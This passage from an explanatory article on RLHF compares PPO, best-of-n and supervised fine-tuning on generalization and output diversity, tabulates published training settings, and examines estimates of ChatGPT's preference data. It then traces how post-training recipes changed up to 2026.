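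In the first task, the models were trained to summarize Reddit posts and tested on both Reddit posts and news articles. Best-of-16 did best on both, followed by PPO and then SFT, and all three did worse on news by about the same amount. In the second task, following instructions, PPO did best, followed by best-of-16 and then SFT. PPO's advantage in generalization was clearest on instructions with several dependent steps, which were the least like the training data.

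The researchers suggest that this may explain why RLHF models do so well with real users, whose requests often differ from the training prompts. The same explanation could apply to ChatGPT, since its trainers made up the new conversations and couldn't anticipate everything the public would ask. The instruction-following result should be treated with some caution, because the SFT model had learned from responses by text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had trained with PPO. Even the version without reinforcement learning was therefore imitating a model trained with it.

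PPO also had a drawback, in that its summaries of the same post were much more alike in wording and meaning than SFT's. The researchers tested this by sampling 16 summaries of each of 500 posts. A third measure, based on contradictions between summaries, showed no meaningful difference.

PPO's summaries of different posts were also slightly more alike, which Kirk and colleagues present as the first rigorous evidence that RLHF causes this kind of mode collapse. Best-of-16 didn't reduce variety between posts, as measured by wording and meaning, so the reward model alone can't explain PPO's effect. A stronger KL penalty didn't restore variety. It made the summaries worse and reduced variety among summaries of the same post.

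The diversity results cover only short summaries, because the measures didn't show clear differences on longer responses. The study used one small model and an AI judge, so its results can't be used to estimate how much PPO improved ChatGPT. It also shows that good responses don't prove a model was trained with PPO, since using a reward model to choose among samples can produce much of the same benefit.

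### How far the results depend on settings

Two teams can both use PPO and still train quite differently. *RLHF Deciphered* describes RLHF as unstable and highly sensitive to hyperparameters, the settings that developers choose before training. Bai and colleagues cut some runs short because they became unstable, and found smaller models generally harder to stabilize. The published settings vary widely:

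| | InstructGPT | Bai and colleagues | Touvron and colleagues | Kirk and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest policy (parameters) | 175 billion | 52 billion | 70 billion | 7 billion |
| Human comparisons collected | 199,000 to 1.2 million | About 162,000 | 1.4 million | About 64,000, for summaries |
| Strength of KL penalty | 0.02 | 0.001 | 0.005 to 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Pretraining text during PPO | Yes, in PPO-ptx | No | No | No |

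The KL penalties for InstructGPT and Anthropic's assistant are the easiest to compare, because in both projects a response that scores one point higher than another is predicted to be preferred 73% of the time. At a KL divergence of 100, InstructGPT's penalty subtracts two points and Anthropic's subtracts 0.1. Bai and colleagues thought Anthropic's penalty might be wholly unnecessary, whereas InstructGPT's researchers got poor ratings without one. Meta rescaled its rewards before subtracting the penalty, so its numbers aren't on the same scale.

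This limits what readers can infer from OpenAI's phrase "the same methods". ChatGPT's training probably included a KL penalty, but the penalty could have been 20 times stronger or weaker than InstructGPT's and the method would still be recognizably the same.

### The estimate of 100,000 prompts

In his textbook, Lambert says that the standard method around the time of ChatGPT's release included training the reward model on about 100,000 prompts, each with a pair of responses. He notes that the InstructGPT paper used 33,000. A reader could easily take the larger number as an estimate for ChatGPT.

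Lambert doesn't present it as one, and he doesn't show how he arrived at it. He appears to be rounding from what labs were doing at the time. He cites Anthropic's assistant paper alongside InstructGPT, and Anthropic had about 118,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 162,000 in total. Anthropic also collected comparisons one pair of replies at a time, as Lambert describes, while InstructGPT's labelers ranked several replies at once. He gives about 100,000 prompts for the reinforcement learning step too. InstructGPT used 31,144 prompts for that step, and Anthropic used more than 500,000, most of them written by a model.

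With one pair of responses each, 100,000 prompts make 100,000 comparisons. InstructGPT had only 33,207 prompts, but they produced at least 199,000 comparisons, counting ties.

Counting prompts is even less informative for a chatbot, because each judged turn counts as a new prompt. Anthropic's conversations typically contained about four comparisons, so 100,000 prompts could come from 25,000 conversations.

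The published projects closest to ChatGPT don't narrow the estimate much. Anthropic had collected about 162,000 comparisons by April 2022 and Meta 1.4 million by July 2023, and ChatGPT's total could fall outside even that range. Dataset size is also a poor guide to workforce size. When Anthropic reviewed its crowdworkers, roughly 20 people had produced about 80% of the data.

### How training recipes had changed by 2026

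Developers have since moved far from the three-step method. Lambert and Timbers (2026), in *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey*, trace the changes through published model reports. For Llama 3, in 2024, Meta ran six rounds of reward modeling, rejection sampling, supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimization, which trains the policy on comparisons without a reward model's scores. Meta still trained in repeated rounds but did not use PPO, the algorithm that OpenAI had named in its launch post.

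Tülu 3, an open model from the same year, was trained with supervised fine-tuning, direct preference optimization and then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The last stage bases the reward on checking the answer, for instance to a math problem, instead of predicting what a person would prefer. Lambert says Tülu 3 used about a million instruction examples, mostly synthetic, and a million preference pairs. InstructGPT had 12,725 demonstration prompts.

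In 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek made reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards the main part of training for its reasoning model R1. The reinforcement learning took 147,000 GPU hours, about 5% of the 2.8 million used for pretraining. InstructGPT's supervised fine-tuning and PPO-ptx training together used less than 2% of the computation used to pretrain GPT-3. Lambert says the computation used for post-training has grown dramatically since the Tülu 3 project introduced the term "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" in the fall of 2024.

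Several developers in 2026 train a group of specialists and then combine their skills in one model, a method called multi-teacher on-policy distillation. They first train separate teachers for areas such as math, coding and tasks that require using tools. A student model then writes its own responses, and training moves its predictions toward those of the relevant teacher:

$$L = E_{y \sim \pi}\left[\sum_t \text{KL}\left(\pi(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\ \|\ \pi_k(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\right)\right]$$

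Here $\pi$ is the student and $\pi_k$ is the teacher for the subject of prompt $x$. This loss pulls the student toward a better model, whereas InstructGPT's KL penalty held the policy near its starting point. The loss also gives the student feedback on every token, while InstructGPT's reward model scored each response as a whole.

Lambert and Timbers explain that training one model on many subjects at once had become expensive, and that improving it in one subject eventually made it worse in another. The Chinese company Xiaomi introduced the multi-teacher method in January 2026 with about six teachers. By June, DeepSeek and Nvidia had each used more than ten. Not every developer has adopted it. Microsoft, for example, trained MAI-Thinking-1 with a recipe closer to R1's.

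These recipes still use human preferences, but RLHF has become one part of a longer process. Lambert writes that leading models such as ChatGPT now go through many rounds of training, and that the developers of the most complex models haven't released full details.
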